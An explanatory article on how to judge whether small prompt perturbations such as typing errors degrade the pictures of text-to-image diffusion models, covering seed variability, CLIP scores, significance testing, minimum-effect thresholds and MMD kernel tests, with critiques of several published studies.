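# Evaluating adversarial attacks on text-to-image diffusion models without labels

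## Why a generated image has no label to check

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Examples include OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, an open-source model that researchers often study. An adversarial attack on such a model alters the prompt slightly, for instance with a typing error, so that the pictures go wrong although a human reader would still understand the text. Researchers use these attacks to test a model's robustness, which is how far its pictures stay the same when the wording changes in ways that should not matter. A perturbation is a small alteration that keeps the prompt's meaning. A perturbed prompt is an adversarial example if its pictures differ from those of the original prompt by a criterion the evaluator has stated.

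The idea of an adversarial attack comes from work on image classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that lead a classifier to give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the usual example, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too faint for the eye to notice.

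Checking an attack on an image classifier takes almost no work. The evaluator runs the classifier once on the altered photograph and compares its label with the correct one. This works because a trained classifier normally returns the same label for the same picture, and because a correct label exists. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) counts a label as an error if it differs from the one a person gave the clean image, on the assumption that the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows. If f is the classifier, x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one, and f labelled x correctly, then the attack has succeeded if f(x′) ≠ f(x).

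Generative models have no agreed standard for what counts as a successful attack. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the models' free-form output. They focus mainly on harmful text from language models, where the difficulty is judging a single answer. Even if images were easy to judge, attacks on image generators would still be hard to evaluate because running the same prompt again usually gives a different picture.

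### From a prompt to a picture

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) illustrate typing errors by changing the prompt "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" to "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky". Two letters are swapped in one word and a letter is doubled in another, but any reader would still know what the writer wanted.

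A diffusion model is trained on real pictures. Software adds random noise to each picture, a little at a time, until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to reverse the process. Given a noisy picture and the step number, the network estimates the noise, and subtracting part of that estimate leaves a slightly cleaner picture. Once the network does this well, the software can start from pure noise and repeat the denoising until it produces a picture that no one took or drew. Some fast models do this in a single step.

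In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder first turns the prompt into embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, that represents a text or an image in a network. Things with similar content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The denoising network receives the text embeddings along with the noisy picture at each step, and they guide it towards the image described, such as a ball on grass. A typing error can disrupt this guidance. "Red" and "rde" may look alike to a person but have little in common as input, because the encoder works on fragments of words that appeared in its training. As Gao and colleagues point out, a changed character can break a familiar word into unrelated fragments with their own embeddings.

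A random number generator produces the starting noise from a seed, which is a whole number. With the same prompt, seed, model and settings, the software produces the same picture, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Most programs choose a new seed for every request unless the user sets one, so each request starts from different noise and produces a different picture.

Some generation methods also add fresh noise between denoising steps. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a large study of seeds, swapped the seed early, midway and late in a 40-step run and found that the starting noise governed the content, while the swaps had no visible effect. The test used the DDIM sampler, which adds no noise between steps in its usual setting, so the result is little evidence about samplers that do. Many newer models use a related technique called flow matching. *Letting Trajectories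 Spread* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models follow deterministic paths, so the starting noise is the only source of randomness.

A prompt therefore determines an output distribution rather than a single picture. This distribution gives the probability that the model produces each possible picture when the seed is random.

### What the seed alone can change

Suppose an evaluator generates one picture from each version of the example prompt. The correctly spelt prompt gives a bright red ball on the left, under a blue sky. The misspelt prompt gives a greyish ball on the right, under a white sky. These differences make the attack look successful, but it may not have been.

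*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* is based on about 46 million images, generated from 22,512 prompts with 1,024 seeds and two models. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, certain seeds kept producing greyscale images whatever the prompt. In SDXL Turbo, a fast one-step model, certain seeds often produced large areas of white sky. The position, size and depth of the main object also depended largely on the seed, and stayed much the same when the researchers changed only the adjective before the noun. So every difference between the evaluator's two pictures could have come from the seed rather than the spelling.

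*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a study of how thieves could recover secret prompts from published pictures, compares the effects of seed and wording more directly. For each of 1,000 prompts, the team generated an image, a second with the same words and a new seed, and a third with the same seed and one style phrase changed (such as "oil painting" or "cinematic lighting"). They measured how far the second and third images were from the first in three ways: the squared difference between the compressed versions of the pictures that the model works on internally; LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person; and CLIP distance, which compares their content using embeddings.

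| Median distance from the first image | New seed, same words | Same seed, one new style word |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference, compressed images | about 1 | about 0.25 |
| LPIPS (appearance) | about 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| CLIP distance (content) | about 0.19 | about 0.12 |

Changing the seed altered the picture more than changing the style word did on all three measures. The gap was widest for the raw comparison and narrowest for content, as it should be, because moving an object within a picture doesn't change what the picture shows. The two sets of content results also overlapped, and in one of the three examples that Mächtle and colleagues print, the style word moved the image further than the seed did (0.22 against 0.12). The experiment changed style words but not the subject, so it cannot show that a misspelt "red" matters less than a new seed. But it does show that a difference between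 two pictures made from different seeds is not evidence about the wording.

Giving both prompts the same seed removes one source of difference, and the right-hand column shows how much smaller the distances become. However, a single seed tests only one sample of starting noise. The misspelling might spoil the picture from seed 7 but not the one from seed 8, and a user who gets a random seed wants to know how often the misspelling spoils the picture.

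Some newer models, however, vary surprisingly little. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found that SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 [schnell] often return nearly identical pictures for one prompt across different seeds. In sets of four images generated from ordinary random noise, the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct items in a set, averaged about 2 for both models. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) likewise describes diffusion and flow models that converge on stereotyped pictures.

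This can be true even though seeds leave strong traces in images. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, a classifier given only the finished image identified the correct seed out of 1,024 with 99.96% accuracy for SDXL Turbo, one of the models that Harrington and colleagues call repetitive. A network can tell pictures apart by traces that no viewer would notice, and the researchers who trained the classifier could not determine which features it used.

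The amount of variation also changes within a single model. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a test of how well image generators follow visual instructions, measured OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 on repeated runs from identical inputs. The average CLIP distance between runs was 0.042 with two visual constraints and 0.124 with four, where the quality of the results also dropped sharply. An evaluator needs fewer images to see a change when a prompt's images vary little, but can only find out how much they vary by generating several.

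### From two labels to two distributions

The classifier check now needs a new form. Let x stand for the original prompt, x′ for the perturbed prompt and Y for the picture that comes out, which is random because the seed is random. Write Pr(Y | X = x) for the output distribution of the original prompt, read as "the probability of each picture, given prompt x". In place of f(x′) ≠ f(x), the condition for an adversarial example becomes:

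Pr(Y | X = x′) ≠ Pr(Y | X = x)

Gao and colleagues (2023) framed an attack as a search for a text close to the original prompt whose output distribution is as far as possible from the original's. In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) used the same framing for verification, which aims to establish, with stated confidence, that a model withstands at least a given share of random perturbations.

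The new condition cannot be checked directly, because an evaluator can read off f(x) but cannot write down Pr(Y | X = x). Calculating the probability of a single picture would require working out which starting noise leads to it, and a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Counting how often each picture appears does not help either, because even a repetitive model will rarely produce the same pixels twice. The evaluator can only generate some pictures from each prompt, each with its own random seed, and use these two samples to draw conclusions about the underlying distributions.

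An evaluator can use a question in place of the missing label, such as whether each picture shows a red ball, but the answer can still vary with the random seed. If the original prompt produces a red ball in 19 of 20 pictures and the misspelt prompt does so in 16 of 20, the evaluator still has to decide whether the drop came from the misspelling or from chance differences between seeds.

### Putting a number on each picture

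Comparing samples is much easier when each picture comes with a single number. The most common choice in this field relies on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one encoder for texts and another for images, and training brought the two into a common space, so that a photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" should receive embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, and below 0 if they point apart. (The CLIP distance in the table above is 1 minus the cosine between two images.)

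The CLIP score compares an image with a text. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, with T for the text encoder, V for the image encoder, x for a prompt and y for an image, it is

CLIPScore(x, y) = max(100 · cos(T(x), V(y)), 0)

A cosine of 0.28 gives a score of 28, and any negative cosine gives 0. The maximum score is 100, but real scores are far lower. Gao and colleagues scored Stable Diffusion's pictures against the prompts that produced them. The averages for four collections of prompts were between about 25 and 29, so a score of 28 is an ordinary good match.

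To test an attack, the evaluator scores two sets of pictures against the original prompt, one generated from that prompt and one from the altered version. The evaluator scores pictures from "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky" against the correctly spelt sentence, since that is what the user meant. If the misspelling has done harm, these pictures should tend to score lower than those from the original prompt.

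### Telling a real drop from luck

Two lists of scores will almost never have exactly the same average, even if both come from the same prompt. A statistical test is a way to judge whether the gap is larger than chance would readily produce. It starts by assuming a null hypothesis, which here is that the misspelling makes no difference and both groups of scores come from the same distribution. The alternative hypothesis is that scores from the misspelt prompt tend to be lower.

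The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis. For example, Mächtle and colleagues compared the effects of changing seeds and style words, and they report a p-value below 0.0001 for the squared difference between compressed images. If both changes altered images equally, a gap at least as large as theirs would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 such experiments. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

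One picture from each prompt is too few to show that a misspelling lowers the score. Suppose a test uses only the order of the scores, and no two scores tie. If the misspelling has no effect, the misspelt prompt will still get the lower score half the time, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.5 however bad the picture looks. With two pictures from each prompt, the four ranks can be divided between the prompts in six equally likely ways. The misspelt prompt gets both of the lowest ranks in only one of them, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. With three pictures from each prompt it is 1/20, or 0.05, and with five it is 1/252, or about 0.004.

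Researchers choose how small the p-value must be to reject the null hypothesis. Many use a threshold of 0.05, which gives a known rate of false positives, cases in which the test indicates a difference that does not exist. Among 100 harmless misspellings, about five would count as adversarial examples because of chance variation between seeds. A stricter threshold lowers this number but makes real damage harder to detect.

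A test's power is its ability to detect real damage, measured as the probability that it finds a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, plan for a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 70% when the misspelling lowers the average score by half a standard deviation. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores scatter around their average. Their test would miss, on average, three out of ten misspellings that do exactly this much harm.

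A test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real difference, grows with the size of the difference and the number of pictures. A large p-value may therefore mean that the misspelling is harmless, or that the evaluator generated too few pictures to detect the harm. With three pictures from each prompt, the test would usually miss a drop of half a standard deviation, but with three thousand, even a drop far too small for any user to notice could be statistically significant.

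## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Because even trivial differences can be statistically significant, the evaluator has to decide beforehand which differences would make a misspelling count as a successful attack. Published studies use three criteria. The broadest is that the output distribution changed at all. The others are that the pictures match the original prompt less well, and that something the prompt names, such as the ball, is missing.

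An attack can succeed by one of these criteria and fail by another. Suppose that "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky" makes the model draw cartoons instead of photographs, and every cartoon shows a red ball, green grass and a blue sky. The output distribution has changed a great deal, but no object is missing and the CLIP score may hardly change. If the misspelling instead fills the background with people and scraps of lettering, the ball, grass and sky are still there, but the score falls because much of the picture is unrelated to the prompt.

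An element can also disappear from the pictures while they still match the original prompt. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) got pictures of the animal from "a photo of a bat", but of a baseball bat when they added "and a ball". A baseball bat also fits "a photo of a bat", so the score against that prompt may fall only slightly even though the animal is gone. When the team plotted the embeddings of 100 pictures of each kind, the animals were closer to the text than the baseball bats were, but the two groups were close together.

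A worse match, or an element that is missing more often, implies that the distribution of pictures has changed. If both prompts gave the same distribution of pictures, every score and yes-or-no answer computed from those pictures would have the same distribution too. But an evaluator who looks only at pictures from the altered prompt can find missing balls even when nothing has changed, because the model may leave the ball out of one picture in five however the user spells "red".

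Some studies define success by one criterion and test for another. Zhang and colleagues define a perturbation as harmless only if the two output distributions are equal. But they test for lower CLIP scores, so their test would probably count the cartoons as harmless.

For the final judgement, Gao and colleagues had three annotators rate how well the pictures from each prompt fitted the original text, and counted an attack as successful if the altered prompt's rating was more than one point lower. They excluded prompts whose rating rose by more than one point from the total, which inflates the success rate. If 70 prompts out of 100 get worse, 10 get better and 20 stay about the same, this rule gives 70/90, or 78%, instead of 70%.

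*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses the second criterion without any threshold. Its robustness score is

(1 − |CLIPScore_original − CLIPScore_perturbed| / CLIPScore_original) × 100%

Because the formula uses an absolute value, an improvement lowers a model's robustness score as much as an equal decline does. The percentages are also easy to misread. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, typing errors lowered the average CLIP score from 27.61 to 23.21, which would be 84% robustness under this formula, yet the annotators judged the same attack successful on 84% of the prompts.

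### Recovering a yes or no

If the prompt names an object, an image classifier or a model that answers questions about pictures can supply the missing label by detecting whether each picture shows the object. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026), which checks whether an online service runs the model it claims to run, asks a judge model whether images "clearly and faithfully represent" the original prompt. The method generates ten images for each test prompt and computes |2r − 1|, where r is the share of images that pass. The result is 1 if all ten answers agree and 0 if they split evenly, in which case the answer depends entirely on the seed.

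Du and colleagues built their whole evaluation on a recovered label. They took the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and wrote a short prompt for each in the form "A photo of" followed by the category name. For the long prompts they had ChatGPT write a description of each category, and people checked that it contained the name. Their software then searched for words to replace or add, while leaving the name itself alone. A classifier based on CLIP assigned each resulting picture to one of the 1,000 categories. If y is the category in the original prompt and h(image) is the classifier's choice, the attack succeeded when

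h(image from x′) ≠ y

This criterion applies the classifier check from earlier work to generated images. By this measure, the attack succeeded for 91.1% of the short prompts and 81.2% of the long ones.

Neither figure shows how much damage the added words did, because the results table gives no failure rate for the unaltered prompts. The procedure also counts an altered prompt as successful after a single misclassified picture, which could be due to the seed or the classifier. Even very simple unaltered prompts can fail. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (Vemishetty, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and two versions of Janus Pro on two-tone pictures that varied only in a geometric shape and its location. The models struggled even with these, based on a comparison of GPT-4o's descriptions of the original and generated pictures.

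Du and colleagues also tested random changes to the prompts, which succeeded for 79.2% of the short prompts and 41.4% of the long ones. The search therefore added only about 12 percentage points on short prompts. It added 40 points on long prompts, but that comparison is less even because the random changes there were smaller. They left the text's CLIP embedding at a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the original, against 0.84 for the searched prompts.

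Forcing the classifier to choose one category causes another problem. One of the successful prompts was "a photo of a sea lion and a spaniel". If the model generates both animals and the classifier outputs "spaniel", the attack counts as a success even though the image contains a sea lion. Testing only whether the image contains a sea lion would avoid this.

### Comparing two failure rates

A recovered label does not remove the need to compare distributions, but it makes them much simpler. Let M be 1 if the named object is missing from a picture and 0 if it is there. M has only two possible values, so a single number describes its whole distribution for each prompt:

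p = Pr(M = 1 | X = x) and p′ = Pr(M = 1 | X = x′)

The attack has done harm if p′ is greater than p. In the ideal classifier case, p is 0 and p′ is 1, and one picture from each prompt is enough. For image generators, both rates usually lie between 0 and 1, so the evaluator has to estimate them.

In the earlier example, the red ball appeared in 19 of 20 pictures from the correctly spelt prompt and 16 of 20 from the misspelt one, so four of the five failures came from the misspelt prompt. If the spelling made no difference, at least four of the five would come from that prompt by chance about 17% of the time. An evaluator using the usual 5% threshold could not call this misspelling an attack, although its observed failure rate is four times as high.

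The drawback of this simplicity is that M depends only on the ball. The sky could turn green in every picture and p′ would stay the same. An evaluator can ask a question about each thing the prompt names, but each added question is another chance for a false positive.

### Comparing pairs of logically equivalent prompts

In *MetaLogic*, Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) try to do without a correct answer. They borrow metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they cannot check a program's output directly. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for x and π − x, and a tester can check that without knowing the sine of x. Similarly, the prompts "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat" should produce pictures with the same contents.

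The team wrote 800 pairs of prompts with the same intended meaning and generated one picture from each prompt, using Flux.dev, an open model, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3. An object detector, Florence-2, listed the objects in each picture. A pair counted as misaligned if the two lists differed in kind or number or, where the prompts specified positions, if the objects stood in a different arrangement. This happened in 59% of pairs for Flux.dev and 71% for DALL-E 3. The rates for the two models together depended on the logical rewrite:

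| Rewrite | What changes between the prompts | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | One prompt uses a double negative | 52% |
| Commutative | The objects change order | 54% |
| De Morgan | A negation moves and "and" swaps with "or" | 59% |
| Associative | Three objects are grouped differently | 73% |
| Distributive | A shared object is repeated in each clause | 86% |

Flux.dev produced misaligned pairs much more often when prompts specified positions. The share was 21% for plain "and" prompts, 63% for prompts that put objects above or below each other, and 85% for prompts that put them to the left or right of each other.

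These figures do not isolate the effect of rewording, because the seed can also change the picture. Unlike a sine program, which returns the same value every time it receives x, an image generator can return different pictures for the same prompt. Even a model unaffected by the rewording could therefore produce many misaligned pairs. If it draws the right objects 60% of the time and makes each of four different mistakes 10% of the time, whichever prompt it gets, two independent pictures agree with probability 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. The remaining 60% of pairs are misaligned, which is almost exactly the figure for Flux.dev.

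The study lacks a control that compares pictures generated from the same prompt with different seeds. If those pictures disagree 55% of the time and pictures from the two wordings disagree 59% of the time, the wording explains little of the disagreement. One result suggests that seeds may matter less on easy prompts, since prompts asking for one of each object gave only about 10% misaligned pairs. That figure combines the effects of the seed, the wording and the detector's mistakes, and it is weak evidence about longer prompts, where the model has more ways to go wrong.

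The rates are better evidence that the models make mistakes, because if only one set of objects is correct and the two pictures differ, at least one picture must be wrong. The team checked samples of the flagged pairs by hand and found about 90% of them genuine. The method can also miss mistakes that both pictures share, such as leaving out the dog.

Even this reading requires each prompt to have one correct answer. Because either animal would satisfy "There is a cat or a dog", Shen and colleagues replaced such prompts with ones in which every alternative contains both animals. However, their De Morgan prompts include statements such as "It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog". Taken literally, a picture of just a cat or just a dog satisfies this, so two correct pictures can show different animals. The rewritten "or" prompts are also long and awkward, which Shen and colleagues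 acknowledge may have skewed the comparison with "and" prompts. The paper gives the misalignment rate for "or" prompts as 65% in the results, 75% in the discussion and 62% in the conclusion, against about 46% for "and" prompts.

### Why "any difference" is a poor criterion

Changing a prompt nearly always changes its embedding, and therefore the pictures, if only by a few pixels, so the two output distributions would be exactly equal only by coincidence. Some changes do leave the input the same. For example, CLIP's tokenizer converts text to lower case, so Stable Diffusion 1.x receives the same input from "SKY" as from "sky". But for most typing errors, the evaluator can know that Pr(Y | X = x′) = Pr(Y | X = x) is false without generating any pictures.

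A test of strict equality therefore says more about the evaluator's budget than about the misspelling. Suppose that the misspelling lowers the average score by δ standard deviations and the evaluator generates n pictures from each prompt. The usual test statistic will be around

z ≈ δ × √(n/2)

and a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when z exceeds about 1.645. However small δ is, a large enough n will get it there. With δ = 0.05, which is a tenth of a CLIP point if the standard deviation is two points, about 2,200 pictures from each prompt will do. A one-sided test on scores at least spares the misspellings that happen to raise the score, but a test for any difference between the distributions would eventually condemn nearly all of them. A model's measured robustness would then fall as its evaluators became more thorough.

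The test that Zhang and colleagues use has this weakness in a milder form. Its null hypothesis is that the two groups of scores do not differ. The difference of half a standard deviation mentioned earlier is used only to plan the number of pictures, so the test can reject the null hypothesis for a smaller drop. At the final stage, with about 59 pictures from each prompt, an observed drop of about 0.39 standard deviations is enough to reject it. The limit on pictures therefore sets the smallest drop that counts, although nobody chose that minimum. With four times as many pictures, a drop about half that size would count.

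A better approach is to choose the smallest difference that matters, Δ, and build it into the hypotheses. If μ and μ′ are the average scores for the original and altered prompts, the null hypothesis becomes μ − μ′ ≤ Δ, and the misspelling counts as adversarial only if there is enough evidence that μ − μ′ > Δ. Using more pictures then makes the verdict more accurate without making smaller drops count as attacks. The evaluator can also compute a confidence interval for the drop, which is a range of values compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies above Δ, the attack succeeded. If the whole interval lies below Δ, the misspelling is harmless for practical purposes. If the interval includes Δ, the evaluator needs more pictures or has to leave the case undecided. The same approach works for missing objects, with p′ − p in place of μ − μ′ and a Δ of, say, ten percentage points.

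The right Δ depends on what the pictures are for, so no formula can give it. If a ball is missing from one more picture in ten, that may not matter to someone who generates several and keeps the best, but it would matter to a company that prints them without checking. Gao and colleagues' rule of more than one point on the annotators' scale is a minimum difference of this kind, and it refers to something people can see. Standard deviations are a less dependable unit, because the scores of a repetitive model such as SDXL-Turbo may vary so little that nobody would notice a change of half a standard deviation.

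The evaluator has to choose Δ before looking at the results. Otherwise, after seeing a drop of 1.2 points, they could set Δ to 1 and call the attack successful, or set it to 1.5 and call the model robust.

### Keeping the prompt's meaning

All of this assumes that the altered prompt still describes the same picture. If it describes something else, the model is right to produce different pictures. The simplest safeguard is a limit on edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Changing "red" to "rde" takes two edits and "sky" to "skky" takes one, so the altered example prompt is three edits from the original. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, typing errors averaged between two and three edits per prompt, and sound-alike replacements averaged between five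 and six.

Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning. Zhang and colleagues point out that "a red ball" becomes "a red bell" with one edit. Gao and colleagues also tried two attack methods from text classification, which replace whole words, and found that they ruined the prompts:

- "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" became "A red field on green grass under a blue sky".
- The white cat asleep on a windowsill became a green cat in one case and a white guy in another.
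- A wooden chair on a beach became a wooden camera.

If an attack changes "ball" to "field" and the model draws a field, the model has done what the prompt asked. But the two words are only four edits apart, so a limit loose enough to allow the sound-alike replacements would also allow this change. Gao and colleagues explain that replacing whole words suits tasks like judging whether a review is favourable, where one odd word seldom changes the answer. Nearly every word matters in an image prompt, so they restricted their attacks to changes within words.

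*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule from earlier work that forbids any edit that creates a new English word. This rules out "bell", but also some harmless mistakes, such as Gao and colleagues' "a read ball" and Zhang and colleagues' "a rad ball". Most readers would understand both.

An attack's success rate can depend on how tightly the altered prompts are constrained. Du and colleagues' software penalised altered prompts that read badly or strayed from the original meaning. Removing those penalties raised the success rate on long prompts from 81.2% to 91.3%, but lowered the similarity between the original and altered texts from 0.84 to 0.37. Even with the penalties, one altered prompt changed "conch snails" to "conch sharks", and a picture of a shark is a reasonable response to that prompt.

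People are the best judges of whether a meaning has survived. Gao and colleagues' annotators did not settle this, since they compared pictures with the original text. A direct check would show readers only the altered prompt and ask what picture they expect. This is slow when an evaluation uses hundreds of perturbations, so Zhang and colleagues automate it. They keep a perturbation only if

cos(T(x), T(x′)) ≥ γ

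where T is CLIP's text encoder and γ is a threshold.

This filter can make the model look more robust than it is. Stable Diffusion 1.x encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, and the filter uses the same encoder or a closely related one. If the encoder handles a typo badly, the embedding moves a long way and the filter discards the altered prompt as a change in meaning, even though any reader would have understood it and the typo may have ruined the images.

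The evidence partly supports this. Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained CLIP text encoders to keep the embedding of a misspelt text close to that of the original. Stable Diffusion produced better pictures from misspelt prompts when it used such an encoder, with the rest of the model unchanged. So at least some of the damage is caused by the movement of the embedding, which is what the filter measures.

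But a typing error can do harm without moving the embedding far. Gao and colleagues compared attacks aimed only at the text encoder with attacks designed to spoil the pictures while keeping the text embedding close to the original. For typing errors in one set of prompts, each point of lost text similarity went with a loss of 0.21 points in image match for the first kind and 0.46 for the second. (One sentence in the paper contradicts itself about these slopes, but the figures and conclusion agree.) Because these are averages over many prompts, they don't show how many harmful errors a particular γ would reject, but they suggest that the filter removes some of the worst errors and leaves others in.

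An evaluator can measure what the filter loses by asking readers which of the rejected perturbations still make sense, then generating pictures from those. If these pictures fail more often than pictures from the perturbations the filter kept, the reported robustness is too high.

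## Comparing two sets of images directly

If a misspelling turns photographs into cartoons, the CLIP score may hardly change, but the image embeddings will still differ because CLIP's image encoder tends to give photographs and drawings different vectors. To check whether the output distribution changed at all, an evaluator can compare the set of embeddings from the altered prompt's images with the set from the reference images, which the model generated from the original prompt.

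### Building a distance from similarities

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions using only similarities between pairs of images. A function called a kernel, k(a, b), computes the similarity of two images from their embeddings a and b, with higher values for embeddings that are more alike. If the misspelling changed nothing, two images from different prompts would be as similar, on average, as two images from the same prompt. MMD measures how far the average similarity between prompts falls below the average similarity within each prompt.

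The formula follows from the distance between two averages. Every valid kernel is an inner product of transformed embeddings, so that k(a, b) = φ(a)·φ(b) for some transformation φ. Let m be the average of φ over images from the original prompt and m′ the average over images from the altered one. The squared distance between the averages is

‖m − m′‖² = m·m + m′·m′ − 2m·m′

The inner product of two averages equals the average inner product over all pairs. So m·m′ is the average similarity between an image from one prompt and an image from the other, and m·m is the average similarity between two separate images from the original prompt. If Y₁ and Y₂ are random images from the original prompt, Y′₁ and Y′₂ are random images from the altered one, and E means the average over random seeds, then

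MMD² = E[k(Y₁, Y₂)] + E[k(Y′₁, Y′₂)] − 2E[k(Y₁, Y′₁)]

The evaluator can compute MMD² from the average similarities between images, without computing φ. If the average similarity is 0.81 within the original set, 0.78 within the altered set and 0.70 between the two sets, then MMD² is 0.81 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.19.

*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2026) uses an equivalent definition of MMD, which is where the word "maximum" comes from. The kernel defines a family of functions, and MMD is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any one of these functions.

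Gao and colleagues used MMD as one of the quantities that their attack tried to make as large as possible. With N reference images y₁ to y_N and N images y′₁ to y′_N from the altered prompt, their estimate is

MMD² ≈ (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(y′ᵢ, y′ⱼ) − (2/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(y′ᵢ, yⱼ) + C

The constant C is the average similarity among the reference images. It is the same for every altered prompt, so a search for the most damaging prompt can ignore it, but an evaluator has to include it when reporting the result. Without C, the example above gives −0.62, and a harmless misspelling would give −0.81 instead of 0.

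### What the cosine kernel misses

For the kernel, Gao and colleagues took the cosine between two image embeddings. This is the same as scaling every embedding to length 1 and taking the inner product, so φ does nothing except rescale. MMD² then reduces to the squared distance between two average vectors:

MMD² = ‖v̄ − v̄′‖²

where v̄ and v̄′ are the averages of the rescaled embeddings. Any change that leaves the average alone gives a distance of zero.

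Two sets of vectors can differ greatly and still have the same average, as an example in two dimensions shows. Suppose half the unit vectors in the first set point at +45 degrees and half at −45 degrees. Their vertical parts cancel, so the average is a horizontal vector of length 0.707. In the second set, 85.4% of the unit vectors point at 0 degrees and 14.6% at 180 degrees. Their average is also horizontal, with length 0.854 − 0.146, or about 0.707. The distance between the sets under the cosine kernel is therefore zero, even though they have no vector in common.

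The cosine kernel detects some changes in variety. When all vectors have length 1, a set that bunches more tightly around the same direction has a longer average vector, so the kernel would usually detect a misspelling that made the pictures more alike. The sets in the example have the same overall spread, but in different directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room for the spread to change direction without changing in size.

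A Gaussian kernel removes the problem:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Here are the averages for the example, with σ = 1:

| | Cosine kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within the first set | 0.500 | 0.684 |
| Average similarity within the second set | 0.500 | 0.784 |
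| Average similarity across the sets | 0.500 | 0.663 |
| MMD² | 0 | 0.141 |

With the cosine kernel, opposite vectors have a similarity of −1, which cancels the +1 of an identical pair. Gaussian similarities are never negative, so this cancellation cannot happen. More generally, the Gaussian kernel is characteristic. Xu and colleagues explain that MMD with such a kernel is zero only if the two distributions are equal. This guarantee applies to the distributions of embeddings, so if the encoder gives two different pictures the same vector, no kernel can separate them.

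The guarantee also assumes unlimited images, and with a limited number the bandwidth σ matters. If σ is tiny, every image resembles only itself, and all three averages are close to zero. If σ is huge, the Gaussian curve is almost straight over the range of the data, and the kernel behaves like the cosine again. A common choice is the median distance between all pairs of images in the two sets. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) uses this bandwidth and a much smaller one, 0.175 times the median, to catch fine differences.

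### Counting each image against itself

In Gao and colleagues' formula, i and j both run over all N images, so the sums include each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1. This pushes the distance upwards. If the misspelling changes nothing and two different images have average similarity s, the expected value of the full estimate is

2(1 − s)/N

In Mächtle and colleagues' experiment, the median CLIP distance between images from different seeds was 0.19, so s is probably around 0.81. With one image from each prompt, the estimate would average 0.38 for a harmless misspelling. With 15 images from each, the number that Gao and colleagues typically used to compute CLIP scores, it would still average 0.025.

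The bias can also skew a search. The part of it that depends on the altered prompt is (1 − s′)/N, where s′ is the average similarity among that prompt's images. With 15 images, a prompt gains 0.027 if s′ is 0.6 but only 0.007 if s′ is 0.9. The search therefore favours whichever of two equally harmful misspellings produces more varied images.

Leaving out each image's comparison with itself and dividing each within-set sum by N(N − 1) instead of N² corrects this, so the estimate averages zero when both sets come from the same distribution. A particular sample can still give a slightly negative estimate of the squared distance, because estimates vary by chance around zero.

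### Turning the distance into a p-value

An MMD² of 0.19 does not by itself show that the misspelling did anything, since chance differences between seeds also produce distances above zero. A permutation test shows how large those chance distances tend to be:

1. Compute the distance between the original set and the altered set.
2. Pool all the images, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance again.
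3. Repeat this many times and find how often a random division gives a distance at least as large as the real one.

If the misspelling has no effect, the real division is one of many equally likely ones, and its distance should not stand out. The test does not assume that the embeddings follow any particular distribution. It also corrects for self-comparisons. When the groups are the same size and the kernel gives every image a similarity of 1 to itself, the estimates with and without self-comparisons rank the divisions in the same order and so give the same p-value.

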